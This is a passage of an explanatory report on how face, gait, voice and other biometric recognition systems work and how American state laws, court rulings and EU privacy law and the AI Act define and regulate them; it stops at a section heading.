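# Regulating biometric identification by signal or by use: face recognition, gait, voice and other markers

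## How does a machine recognise a person, and what can a law take hold of?

Biometric recognition is the use of machines to recognise people by their bodies or behaviour. Face recognition is the best-known kind; others use fingerprints, irises, voices or the way someone walks. Police use it to look for wanted people in crowds and to identify suspects in pictures. Airports use it to check travellers against their passports, and many people use it to unlock their phones. A camera can record a face from across a street without the person noticing, which is a large part of why lawmakers have worried more about faces than fingerprints, and why many of their laws restrict face recognition but not other methods. The laws usually have a broader aim, because people who object to police scanning a crowd mostly object to the police knowing who is in it, and police could in principle learn that some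 other way.

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition, and other cities soon followed. Other ways of identifying people were already in development. *Global restrictions on facial recognition speed up development of new biometric surveillance*, a trade-press article published by Biometric Update that September, described Chinese police testing software that recognises people by their gait, and a Pentagon laser that identifies a person by heartbeat. In the same month, the security writer Schneier (2019), in *New Biometrics*, pointed to a list that also included scent and the microbiome, the bacteria that live in and on a body. The trade article does not support its headline's claim that the restrictions sped up the new research. One project it cites, a University of California app that detects movement in a room through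 Wi-Fi signals, dates from 2018, before any city had acted.

### From camera image to decision

Suppose a camera on a shopping street records a woman walking past, and the police want to know whether she is on a list of wanted people. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, divides the software into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The software receives images from a camera, and its output usually goes to a person.

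Street footage is harder to use for face recognition than a phone photo, because almost all security cameras record a scene without detecting the faces in it, whereas a phone will often find the face, focus on it and set the exposure to suit. The recognition software then finds the face in the frame, turns it upright, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too small to show individual hairs or skin pores.

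A neural network (a program that developers tune on examples instead of writing out rule by rule) then turns the square into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on labelled photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Systems of the 1960s compared distances such as the width of the mouth, but no single number in a modern template has such a plain meaning. A template is still not anonymous, because someone who holds one can, with some difficulty, turn it back into a picture that resembles the face.

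The comparator measures how much the woman's template differs from a stored one. The stored templates or images, usually linked to names, make up the reference database, which is called a watchlist if it contains people an operator is looking for. Each comparison gives a similarity score, which people often misread as a probability. One developer's scale runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 19,000, and no standard governs either. A low score can mean that the templates come from different people, or that they come from the same person but one photograph was blurred.

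The operator chooses a threshold, and a score above it sets off an alert. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The British Home Office says that in its new national service for searching stored photographs, too, the software makes suggestions and trained operators decide. How much protection this gives depends on the reviewer. The National Academies warn that reviewers may lack training and work under time pressure, and that a score that looks strong can bias them.

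Other signals go through much the same steps. A gait system detects a walking figure and computes its template from a series of video frames, while a voice system starts from a stretch of audio. Once the template exists, the system compares lists of numbers, and the procedure depends little on which part of the body they came from, though that can determine whether a law applies.

### Four different tasks

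Verification is a one-to-one check. The woman presents a passport, and the software compares her face with the picture stored in it to answer the question the National Academies phrase as "Are you who you claim to be?" She generally knows about the check and wants it to succeed.

Identification is a one-to-many search to find which person in a reference database, if any, a sample belongs to. The person being identified makes no claim about who she is and may not know that the search is happening. The watchlist on the shopping street is one example. Detectives more often submit a picture of an unknown suspect without setting a similarity threshold, and get back a ranked list of the most similar faces in the database for a human to sort through.

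Re-identification means recognising that the person in one recording is the person in another, and it does not require a name. An analyst can follow an unnamed woman from a station camera to a shop camera to her front door, and her address then makes her name fairly easy to find.

Categorisation by trait sorts people into groups, such as by age or sex, without identifying them. The National Academies exclude it from their study because experts do not normally count it as face recognition. Public debate often confuses the two. The well-known 2018 study *Gender Shades* found that commercial software classified up to 35 per cent of dark-skinned women as men, but it tested software that guesses gender, not software that recognises people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office drew the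 distinction but, for its own purposes, used "facial recognition technology" to cover detection, analysis and recognition.

Categorising people can also be used to find one of them. In an attribute search, an operator looks through video for people who fit a description, such as a tall man with a grey hood and a red rucksack. Each label alone fits thousands of people, but together they may fit only one person in a given district on a given afternoon.

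### Errors, and why the length of the list matters

A recognition system can wrongly match two different people, or it can fail to match two samples of the same person, as when a wanted man walks past a camera and no alert sounds. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system calls a match. Raising the threshold, which is the similarity score required for a match, reduces false matches but increases misses, and no threshold eliminates both.

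A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible. It is the default setting, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, in the one-to-one tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs on face recognition software. On a phone it would be excellent, since a stranger who tried to unlock it would succeed about once in a million attempts. On a street, with a watchlist of 10,000, every passer-by goes through 10,000 comparisons, and each is another chance of a false match. NIST gives the formula. If the list holds N people and the false match rate is FMR, the chance that someone who is not on the list sets off an alert is

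1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or approximately N × FMR when the result is small.

Here that is 10,000 × 0.000001, or about 1 per cent. If 50,000 people who are not on the list walk past, about 500 of them trigger an alert. Suppose that 20 wanted people walk past as well and the system catches 18. Officers then have some 518 alerts to deal with, and about one in 29 is right. (A significant minority of search algorithms do not compare entry by entry, and for those only a trial can give the figure.)

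The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, says the false alert rate should be 1 in 1,000 or lower in most scenarios. The result in the example above is ten times that limit, but current police systems do far better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. The laboratory searched their faces against 180,000 custody photographs, then scaled down the number of false alerts in proportion to get figures for shorter watchlists.

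| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts, watchlist of 18,000 | False alerts, watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, these results imply a false match rate of roughly one in a hundred million per comparison, a hundredth of the rate in the example. However, they rest on only seven false alerts, from three of the volunteers. Computer Weekly reported a similar result from an earlier test of a rival product, which gave a false alert for 1 in 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000. At that rate, the 50,000 passers-by in the example would produce about eight false alerts instead of 500.

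Lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 finds two or three more of every hundred listed people but triples the false alerts. At 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, the expected false alert rate is about 1 in 375 for Black women, compared with 1 in 1,900 overall, though the margin of error is wide.

Police forces report even lower false alert rates in operation. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, alongside 962 arrests. A low rate does not guarantee that the system is useful. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned over 500,000 faces, produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. Outsiders also have trouble checking such counts. Statewatch's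 *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the Metropolitan Police had not released the full evaluation of a Croydon pilot for which it announced a single false alert. Nobody can count misses on an ordinary street, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed. The laboratory could count them only because it had logged its volunteers' walks.

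Searches of stored photographs have a different headline measure, rank-1 accuracy, which is the share of searches that put the right person at the top of the list, counting only searches for people who are in the database. The National Academies report that the best algorithms of 2023 reached 99.9 per cent against 12 million police mugshots when the photographs were good. The measure does not cover searches for a suspect who was never in the database, when a search with no threshold still puts somebody at the top. With a poor picture, the right person can come well down the list. For one heavily blurred image, all but two of the algorithms that NIST tested failed to find the match; one of the two ranked 15 strangers above it, and the other placed it 42nd. Such a result might still give a detective a useful lead, but somebody would have to rule out all the strangers.

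### Where a law can act

A law can regulate any step in the chain, or who runs it and why. It can single out a signal, for example by forbidding software that compares faces. It can regulate the template by requiring consent before anyone computes or keeps one. It can restrict the database, for example by barring police from searching driving-licence photographs. It can regulate identification itself, whatever the means, for example by requiring a warrant before police identify a stranger in a crowd. It can depend on purpose, allowing a search for a missing child but forbidding the same search for people at a protest. It can also bind only some users, such as police but not shops.

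The scope of a signal-based rule depends on which trait a system measures, while the scope of a use-based rule depends on what someone does to people, who does it and for what purpose. Real statutes mix the two, and the quickest way to classify a provision is to change the signal, keep everything else the same and see whether the provision still applies. A rule that police may not use face recognition at protests depends on the signal, even though it also names a user and a setting, because police could still identify marchers by their gait. A rule that police may not identify marchers by any technical means without a warrant would still apply if they switched to gait.

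Signal-based rules are inherently open to substitution, the replacement of a prohibited method with a permitted one that serves the same purpose. Their advantage is a fairly clear boundary, since an inspector can usually establish whether software compares faces. Use-based rules prevent substitution only if they define their key terms broadly enough. If a rule defines "identify" as attaching a name, it does not cover an analyst who follows an unnamed woman to her front door.

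### Five test systems

Five systems make a reasonable test of any legal wording because they differ in the signal they use, the task they perform and whether they measure a body.

1. **A face search of licence photographs.** Police have a still of an unknown suspect and search it against a state's driving-licence pictures. The operator sets how many candidates the software returns and how similar each must be, as the National Physical Laboratory (2025) describes for searches of this type, and an officer chooses among them. This is identification by face, the case that most lawmakers have had in mind.

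2. **A gait match on street video.** A burglar kept his face covered. Software compares his walk with the walk of a man on another camera, which is re-identification, or with a database of named people's walks, which is identification.

3. **A voice match on a recorded call.** Investigators have a recording of an unknown caller and compare it with stored voice templates. There is no camera and no image, so a law about video or photographs does not touch it.

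4. **A search for clothing and build across many cameras.** An officer enters a description and the software returns every figure that fits, with times and places. Nothing in the description is unique to one person or lasts beyond a change of clothes, but it can be enough to trace someone's route for a day.

5. **Following a phone by its identifier.** Someone with access to location records picks out one device and traces where it has been. The system measures nothing about the owner's body, and it needs no similarity score or threshold, because two identifiers are either the same or different. The phone still spends most nights at its owner's home.

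## What do American laws count as face recognition or biometric data?

San Francisco forbids its departments to use face recognition, which the City and County of San Francisco (2019) defined as "an automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by their face. Because the software only has to assist, police cannot avoid the ban by having an officer make the final choice among candidates. Verification also counts, so a city employee who unlocked a work phone by face would break the rule. Departments may own devices with face recognition built in if nobody uses it. They may not ask another agency to run a search for them, because the exception for results from outside covers only those the department did not request.

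The ordinance is much narrower in the signals it bans. It includes gait and voice recognition in a longer list of "surveillance technology" that also includes iris recognition, number-plate readers and cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast to pick up the identifiers of nearby phones. Departments may generally use these once the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, has approved a written policy. The drafters evidently knew about gait recognition and chose not to ban it. Since Proposition E, a ballot measure of March 2024, the police have not needed approval in advance. They can start using a new technology, submit a policy within a year, and continue unless the Board votes to disapprove it.

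The false arrest of a driver, Denise Green, prompted the review that led to the ordinance, according to *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019). The case involved a license plate reader rather than face recognition. The reader had misidentified Green's car as stolen, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The ordinance included plate readers among the technologies that require approval.

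### Four state laws, mostly about companies

Illinois, Texas, Washington and California have laws on biometric data in general, which apply mainly to businesses. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires a company to tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get their written consent. Its definitions section, *740 ILCS 14/10*, last amended in August 2024, limits "biometric identifier" to "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". It excludes photographs, tattoo descriptions and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. "Biometric information" covers any information, in whatever format, that is based on an identifier and used to identify someone, but not information derived from the excluded items. The Act does not apply to state and local government agencies, so it does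 not restrict face searches by Illinois police forces.

The list in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* is almost identical, with a "record" of hand or face geometry in place of a scan. The law applies when someone captures an identifier for a commercial purpose. Amendments in force since January 2026 kept the list but added exemptions. One covers training AI models, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual. Another covers AI systems meant to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, harassment or "any other illegal activity", so a shop that uses face recognition against thieves could now argue that it is exempt from the consent rule. The same Act (Texas Legislature, 2025) separately restricts biometric identification by government, but only if gathering people's pictures from the internet would infringe a constitutional or other legal right.

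The Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers*, a consumer law of 2017, starts with a wider definition. It covers data from "automatic measurements of an individual's biological characteristics", including fingerprints, voiceprints, retinas, irises and "other unique biological patterns", but excludes any photograph, video or audio recording "or data generated therefrom". A company must give notice, get consent or offer an opt-out only when it enrols people in a database for a commercial purpose, which the law limits to selling or disclosing the data for unrelated marketing. Security uses are exempt.

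The 2017 law defines "enroll" as making a template "that cannot be reconstructed into the original output image". Reversing a face template is difficult but possible, so a company whose templates were easy to reverse could argue that it had never enrolled anybody, and thus benefit from its weak security. Quarles' *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act* describes a later state law with a generally broader definition of biometric data, but that law excludes employees, and the 2017 law remains in force.

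California's consumer privacy law has by far the widest definition of the four. The state re-enacted it in July 2025. The text, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), covers physiological, biological and behavioural characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish identity. The definition "includes, but is not limited to" faces, voices, keystroke patterns and "gait patterns or rhythms". A further bill to amend the section, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2026. The law binds only businesses above certain thresholds, such as handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households a year.

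### The five systems under the five laws

The table applies each definition to the five test systems. The user is assumed to be a San Francisco department in the first column and a large company in the others, because four of the laws would not apply if the police were the user. The table also does not account for exemptions for particular purposes, such as the Texas one for investigating crime.

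| System | San Francisco's ban | Illinois | Texas | Washington | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search of licence photographs | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Gait match on street video | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Voice match on a recorded call | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Covered |
| Search for clothing and build | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Disputed |
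| Following a phone by its identifier | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered as biometric data |

A Washington biometric privacy law does not cover the face search because the template comes from a photograph. The Illinois and Texas laws do not cover gait because it is not on their lists of biometric identifiers. California's law names gait, but it is debatable whether it covers a system that only links one unnamed walker to another, because the data must serve "to establish individual identity".

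The search for clothing and build is disputed in California for a different reason. A person's build is a physiological characteristic, and the definition allows for characteristics used "in combination with each other or with other identifying data", so a lawyer could argue that build plus a red rucksack qualifies. The answer matters less in California than it would elsewhere, because the state also regulates "personal information", which includes visual information, location data and unique identifiers if someone could reasonably link them to a particular consumer. The law also covers the phone through this category. In San Francisco, the systems outside the ban can still count as surveillance technology, which is subject to the approval rules described above.

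### When the list is closed

The simplest cause of the gaps in the table is a list that a court cannot extend. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Rivera et al v. Google, Inc* (2017), Judge Edmond Chang observed that many statutes name a few items and then add a general phrase to catch similar ones. The Illinois definition has no such phrase. It names its identifiers "one-by-one", and Chang read the list as complete. On that reading, legislators would have to amend the Act to cover gait, even though gait identifies people just as a voice does. Nevada's consumer health data law, like California's, does include gait and keystroke patterns, according to BCLP's *Washington My Health Data Act FAQs Processing Biometric Data*.

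A closed list can also become outdated for the markers it already names. "Face geometry" suits the distance-measuring systems of the 1960s better than the templates of a modern neural network. Meta, Facebook's parent company, emphasized this in a case about its photo-tagging feature, with evidence that the numbers in its templates reveal no geometric information and do not correspond to eyes, noses or the distances between them. The court repeated the point but decided the case on another ground. If a later court adopted it, even face recognition might fall outside a list that was written to cover it.

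### When the law excludes data by its source

The plaintiff in *Rivera*, Lindabeth Rivera, had no Google Photos account, but someone who did took about eleven pictures of her on an Android phone in Illinois. The phone uploaded them automatically, and according to the complaint, Google scanned each one to make a template of her face. Google replied that the Act excludes photographs, and that "biometric information" excludes anything derived from an excluded item. Under Google's reading, a template computed from a photograph was outside the Act, and only a scan made in person could count.

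Chang rejected this argument. The plaintiffs were not complaining about the photographs, and the template was itself a scan of face geometry, which is on the list. The definition also doesn't specify how a company must take its measurements. A fingerprint counts whether it is in ink or in a digital image, and Chang saw no reason to treat a face differently. As Proskauer's *Court Refuses to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Action over Facial Recognition Technology* (2017) explains, Chang read the companion term, "biometric information", as preventing an "end-around" in which a company converts an identifier into another format and claims the Act no longer applies.

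The ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and it does not bind other courts. Perkins Coie's *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds* reports that Google eventually won in December 2018, when the court found no injury sufficient to support a federal lawsuit. But the ruling's reasoning about photographs is persuasive. Practically all face recognition starts from a camera image, so under Google's reading the entry for faces in the Illinois list would have covered almost nothing.

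Washington's legislature adopted roughly the rule that Google wanted. The law excludes "data generated therefrom", and it is hard to see how ordinary face recognition could still be covered. The law lists voiceprints among its examples of biometric identifiers, yet a voiceprint normally comes from an audio recording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington's New Biometric Privacy Law* (2017) warned that, depending on how courts interpret the exclusion, it could remove speaker recognition from the law. "Voiceprint" could be read to cover only systems that measure live speech without recording it, but that reading would not help with a recorded call. Private plaintiffs cannot ask a court to settle the question, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

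An exclusion of this kind also makes coverage depend on the sensor, even when the person and the walk are the same. A gait template made from video is excluded. A floor that measures the pressure of footsteps produces no video, so its data might be covered as a "unique biological pattern", provided a court agreed that a way of walking is biological.

Legislators have a decent reason to exclude photographs themselves, since a company that hosted holiday photos might otherwise need written consent from everyone in the background. Illinois excludes the photograph but, on Chang's reading, still covers the template, while Washington excludes both.

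### Identifying, or being able to identify

The hardest disputes concern data that belongs to a listed type but has not identified anyone. Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how Facebook's tagging feature processed them. The software computed a template of each face, which Facebook called a face signature, and compared it with the stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had turned face recognition on. It deleted the signature immediately afterwards, whether or not it found a match.

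The trial judge had thought it absurd to require consent from strangers, but the Ninth Circuit held that the Act protects any "person", not just customers. Zellmer still lost, because the judges reasoned that an identifier is "one that identifies", so a scan of face geometry that cannot identify anyone is not a biometric identifier, even though the Act lists such scans. They found no real dispute that Zellmer's face signature could not identify him. A Facebook product manager had stated that nobody could reverse-engineer it. Zellmer had answered that signatures could predict age and gender, but those predictions only narrow down who someone might be, and the software had once matched him to a woman.

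The legal rule is reasonable, but the court's application of it fits awkwardly with how recognition works. Identifying someone requires comparing templates, not reversing one, and Facebook made such comparisons for its users. Facebook could not identify Zellmer because it had no stored template of him, so the result depended on who was in its reference database. A shop that scans every customer against a watchlist and discards the non-matches could make much the same argument about everyone not on the list. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed. The judges limited their finding to the evidence before them and left open whether creating a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it.

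The Ninth Circuit, a western federal court, was also interpreting an Illinois statute. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, noted that it is not ordinarily the leading authority on that law, and that the Illinois Supreme Court might eventually need to resolve disagreement among courts.

*Zellmer* approved an earlier ruling that the Act applies if a company could identify someone from the data, even if it never does. That idea has worked against Meta in a voice case, *Delgado v. Meta*. An Illinois woman who used audio features on Facebook and Messenger alleged that the company had collected her voiceprint. Meta answered that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case in Meta's favour because there was evidence that the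 company could link recordings to people, through account records and systems that estimate which data belong to the same user. It also did not matter that the woman had never formally enrolled her voice.

Illston made that decision in May 2026, and Meta asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), Meta argued that a recording does not become a voiceprint merely because a company could convert it into another kind of data and combine that with more data to identify the speaker. MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* reports that the judge refused. Meta's objection has some merit. If being able to identify the speaker is enough, the same voicemail might be biometric data at a company with a billion user accounts and an ordinary recording at a dentist's office. Illston declined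 to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

That uncertainty now affects software that transcribes meetings, which often has to work out who said what. In August 2025 two people sued one provider, Otter.ai. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) describes their claim that it collects the voiceprints of people in video conferences without written consent. Otter argued that it merely serves the host of the meeting and that nobody had suffered a concrete injury, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the Illinois biometric claim and the main wiretapping claims go ahead and dismissed some others, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The ruling means only that the complaint describes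 a plausible violation, and nobody has yet proved that Otter makes voiceprints. A transcriber that merely labels people as Speaker 1 and Speaker 2 is re-identifying them within one recording, and it remains open whether the Illinois law covers that.

Other suits make similar claims. National Law Review's *Lawsuit Alleges Fireflies.AI Corp. Illegally Collects Biometric Data from Virtual Meetings* (2025) describes one against a rival transcription company. A court order reproduced in Open Class Actions' *Amazon Alexa Class Action Certification* (2025) partly granted a request to let users of Amazon's voice assistant sue as a group. *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints* (Robert, 2026) reports a complaint by shoppers.

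An earlier version of California's definition of biometric data, on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, covered characteristics that "can be used" to establish identity. The current version covers them only if a business uses them, or intends to use them, for that purpose. This excludes security video that a company keeps but never analyses. It also means that years of footage of people walking could accumulate outside the definition until someone decides to run gait software on it.

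### In defence of the closed list

Defenders of the Illinois approach can reply that, despite these faults, the law has had the most effect. A company that wants fingerprint clocks for its staff can tell from the list that it needs consent, and an employee's lawyer can tell from it that there is a case. The Act lets individuals sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if greater. Class actions can multiply these sums by thousands, so it matters that everyone can tell in advance what counts. MLex lists Meta, Google, TikTok and Clearview AI, which sells face searches, among the companies that have paid large settlements. One of Meta's, over Instagram, was $68.5 million, according to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a filing by lawyers who are suing the company again.

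Judges might also have narrowed an open definition if it had carried the same penalties. There is a hint of this in *Zellmer*, where the Ninth Circuit favoured its reading partly because that reading would not force Meta to abandon key services or "risk perpetual liability".

That certainty has limits, though. Voiceprints have been on the Illinois list since 2008, but in 2026 a federal judge declined to define the term. Litigation was needed to establish that a template made from a photograph could count. The lawsuits also result at least as much from individuals' right to sue as from the list. Texas has had nearly the same list since 2009 but leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024, far more than the Instagram settlement, but residents had to wait for the attorney general to decide to bring the case.

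California does the reverse, combining a wide definition with weaker protection. In another 2026 case, Meta argued that California's law should govern the claims of Illinois residents. MLex reports that Judge Nancy Rosenstengel refused because the Illinois Act protected them better. A legislature could combine California's definition with Illinois's remedies, but none of these five laws does, so they offer no direct evidence of how courts and companies would respond.

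## Why do European definitions of biometric data and identification leave gaps?

The European Union's two main definitions of biometric data cover physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. Unlike the closed list in Illinois law, they name faces and fingerprints only as examples, so neither needs amending to cover gait. The gaps come from other conditions, such as what the operator wants the data for and whether the system compares the data with something that counts as a database.

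The older definition is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, which has applied to companies and most public bodies since 2018. A companion law, the Law Enforcement Directive, uses the same definition and covers police investigating crimes. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk. It prohibits some practices and allows others, classed as "high-risk", only if suppliers and users meet requirements on, for example, accuracy and human oversight. Both the AI Act and a privacy law can apply to the same system.

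The main official interpretations of the Act are the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which it put out for consultation in May 2026. Such guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

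### Two definitions, clause by clause

Both definitions cover only personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" of someone's characteristics, so ordinary video does not count until software measures something in it. This deals with photographs more neatly than the American statutes do, because a holiday picture is not biometric data, but a template computed from it can be.

The GDPR also requires that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. The AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has no such condition. The European Commission explains in its 2026 draft that the Act also has to cover systems that use bodily data for other purposes, such as guessing emotions or sorting people into groups. A camera that looks for angry faces processes biometric data under the AI Act even if nobody could identify a person from its measurements.

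The GDPR's condition could exclude weak signals. If gait software often confuses people, its seller can argue that the templates do not allow *unique* identification and so are not biometric data. This argument gets stronger as the software gets less accurate, even though the people it mistakes for someone else need no less protection. A regulator could answer that no biometric system is perfect, and that even face recognition would fail a test that demanded certainty.

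The GDPR's strictest protection also depends on purpose. Article 9 forbids processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, but it includes biometric data only when someone processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the equivalent article for police allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary, with safeguards and a basis in law. A shop that computes templates only to estimate its customers' ages could therefore argue that Article 9 does not apply. It would still need a lawful reason to collect the data, because the GDPR's ordinary rules cover all personal data.

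The AI Act defines biometric data broadly but identification more narrowly. "Biometric identification" means recognising people automatically "for the purpose of establishing the identity of a natural person", by comparing their biometric data with those of individuals "stored in a database". The Act's main restrictions depend on the term "remote biometric identification", which also requires that people are identified without their active involvement, typically at a distance, and that the comparison is with a "reference database". According to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* reproduces, this term covers any signal, "irrespectively of the particular technology, processes or types of biometric data used".

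### The five systems under European law

The table covers police use of each system, so the first column applies the GDPR's definition through the Law Enforcement Directive. The gait match has two entries because the answer depends on what the software compares the walk with.

| System | Biometric data under the privacy laws | Remote biometric identification under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Face search of licence photographs | Yes | Yes |
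| Gait match with a database of named people | Yes, if accurate enough | Yes |
| Gait match between two cameras | Probably | Disputed |
| Voice match on a recorded call | Yes | Yes |
| Search for clothing and build | Clothing no, build arguable | Probably not |
| Following a phone by its identifier | No | No |

European definitions cover gait and voice much better than most of the American laws do. The European Commission gives both as examples in its 2025 guidelines, along with software that identifies the author of a fraudulent message by typing rhythm. In examples added in the 2026 draft, police compare a fugitive's stored gait profile with footage from transport hubs, and investigators compare recordings with a database of voiceprints.

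Even uses that fall within the definition can face little restriction. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, the Act requires them to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours of starting. The request goes to a court or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. But the Act exempts the "initial identification" of a potential suspect. According to the European Commission, police need authorisation to find out where a suspect is, but not to find out who a person is. In one of its examples of exempt use, police take a face from video of a stabbing and compare it with national databases. The face search of licence photographs would be exempt in the same way, although the software would still be high-risk.

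Clothing is the clearest exclusion. Under the 2026 draft, a system that follows a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket does not use biometric data. Build is harder to classify, because the Act's preamble lists body shape among the features that can identify people, and the draft includes height and "frame" in a combination of traits that could do so. Yet the draft also excludes a system that follows a fleeing suspect across cameras by "clothing colour and body outline", as long as it does not extract or match biometric features. It is hard to see how software could match a body outline without measuring the body. Systems that match whole figures may also combine clothing and body in one template, in which case even the developer might not know which produced a match.

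The European Commission regards a search from a witness's description as biometric categorisation rather than identification, because the software sorts people into groups and has no template of the person sought. The draft gives the example of police looking for a thin woman in her mid-thirties, between 160 and 165 centimetres tall, with dark hair and brown eyes. Categorisation is high-risk only if the system infers something sensitive, such as ethnic origin or health, and height and hair colour do not qualify. An officer could therefore search a whole city's video by bodily description and avoid the Act's rules on identification.

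The phone is outside both biometric definitions, although its location records are still personal data. The draft reaches the same result for transport tickets that show a suspect's movements and for drones that find lost hikers by their devices' radio signals, although it states that the drones "can be used to identify individuals".

### Following someone without knowing who she is

Suppose software computes a template from a woman's body and walk at a station, then looks for the same template on one camera after another until she reaches her front door. Nobody has a watchlist or knows her name. Police are banned from using remote biometric identification live in the street unless they have an exception, but the ban covers this tracking only if it counts as remote biometric identification.

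The Act's wording gives the police a reasonable argument. They have not established anyone's identity, at least until she gets home, and a "reference database" most naturally means a collection that already existed. In 2025 the European Commission referred to data "already stored" in a repository, such as a criminal database. Its 2026 draft excludes "establishing links between criminal cases based on biometric samples" from identification. It also excludes software that works out how people moved around a crime scene, even by comparing faces, provided police use only material linked to the scene and do not match anyone against outside databases. And since every comparison needs something to compare with, the requirement seems to exclude very little if a single template in a computer's memory counts as a reference database.

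The European Commission, however, concluded in 2025 that following people can count as identification, for example "to see in which direction a suspect escapes". It based this on one of the exceptions to the ban on live identification, which allows the "localisation or identification" of people suspected of serious crimes. An exception for locating suspects would be pointless if the ban did not cover locating them.

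The European Commission went further in 2026. Under its draft, identity includes more than a person's civil identity, and a reference database may hold the data of just one individual. Even a template made from a single picture or audio recording "could be considered a 'reference database'". In one example, a witness to a kidnapping gives police a video of the suspect's face, and they search for that face in footage from other cameras along the escape route. The draft treats this as a search with remote biometric identification and expressly allows for the target of such a search to be unknown. Apart from the crime, the woman at the station is in much the same position as this suspect.

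The argument for covering her seems stronger when somebody has picked her out. An operator who stores her template to find her again is using it just as police use a watchlist with one entry, and according to the preamble the term should be "defined functionally". On this reading, the database requirement would still exclude searches by description, in which the software stores nothing about a particular person. It should not matter that the template is temporary, since under the 2025 guidelines a face database "may be temporary", although that passage concerns a different ban.

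It is less clear how the definitions apply to a system that tracks everyone without trying to identify anyone. A station operator studying crowd movement might compute a template for each passenger, compare each new template with recent ones, and delete them all at midnight. Thousands of temporary templates resemble a database more than a single template does, but the operator is not trying to establish anyone's identity. However, the purpose can change after the software has done the matching. If the operator has kept the passengers' routes, an officer could look up where one of them went the next day, without any further matching. The European Commission tries to prevent this kind of evasion by assessing the parts of a combined system as a whole. That should work when a supplier sells crowd analysis and person search together, but less well when a customer finds a new use for old records.

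The draft also contradicts itself, or nearly does. It excludes linking criminal cases by biometric samples, but one of its examples of initial identification is a burglary in which police compare a face from a security camera with biometric traces from other crime scenes to learn whether one person committed several offences. These look like the same activity. If the wording survives, a police force could choose whether to call such a search case linking or initial identification.

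The question is simpler under the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive because neither mentions a reference database. A template that picks out the same woman at the next camera distinguishes her from everyone else, and the GDPR's preamble lists "singling out" as a means of identifying someone. The better reading is that the software processes her data to identify her uniquely, even if nobody learns her name. Even if a court disagreed, the data would still relate to an identifiable person, so the ordinary privacy rules would apply.

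### Some bans depend on the signal and others on the use

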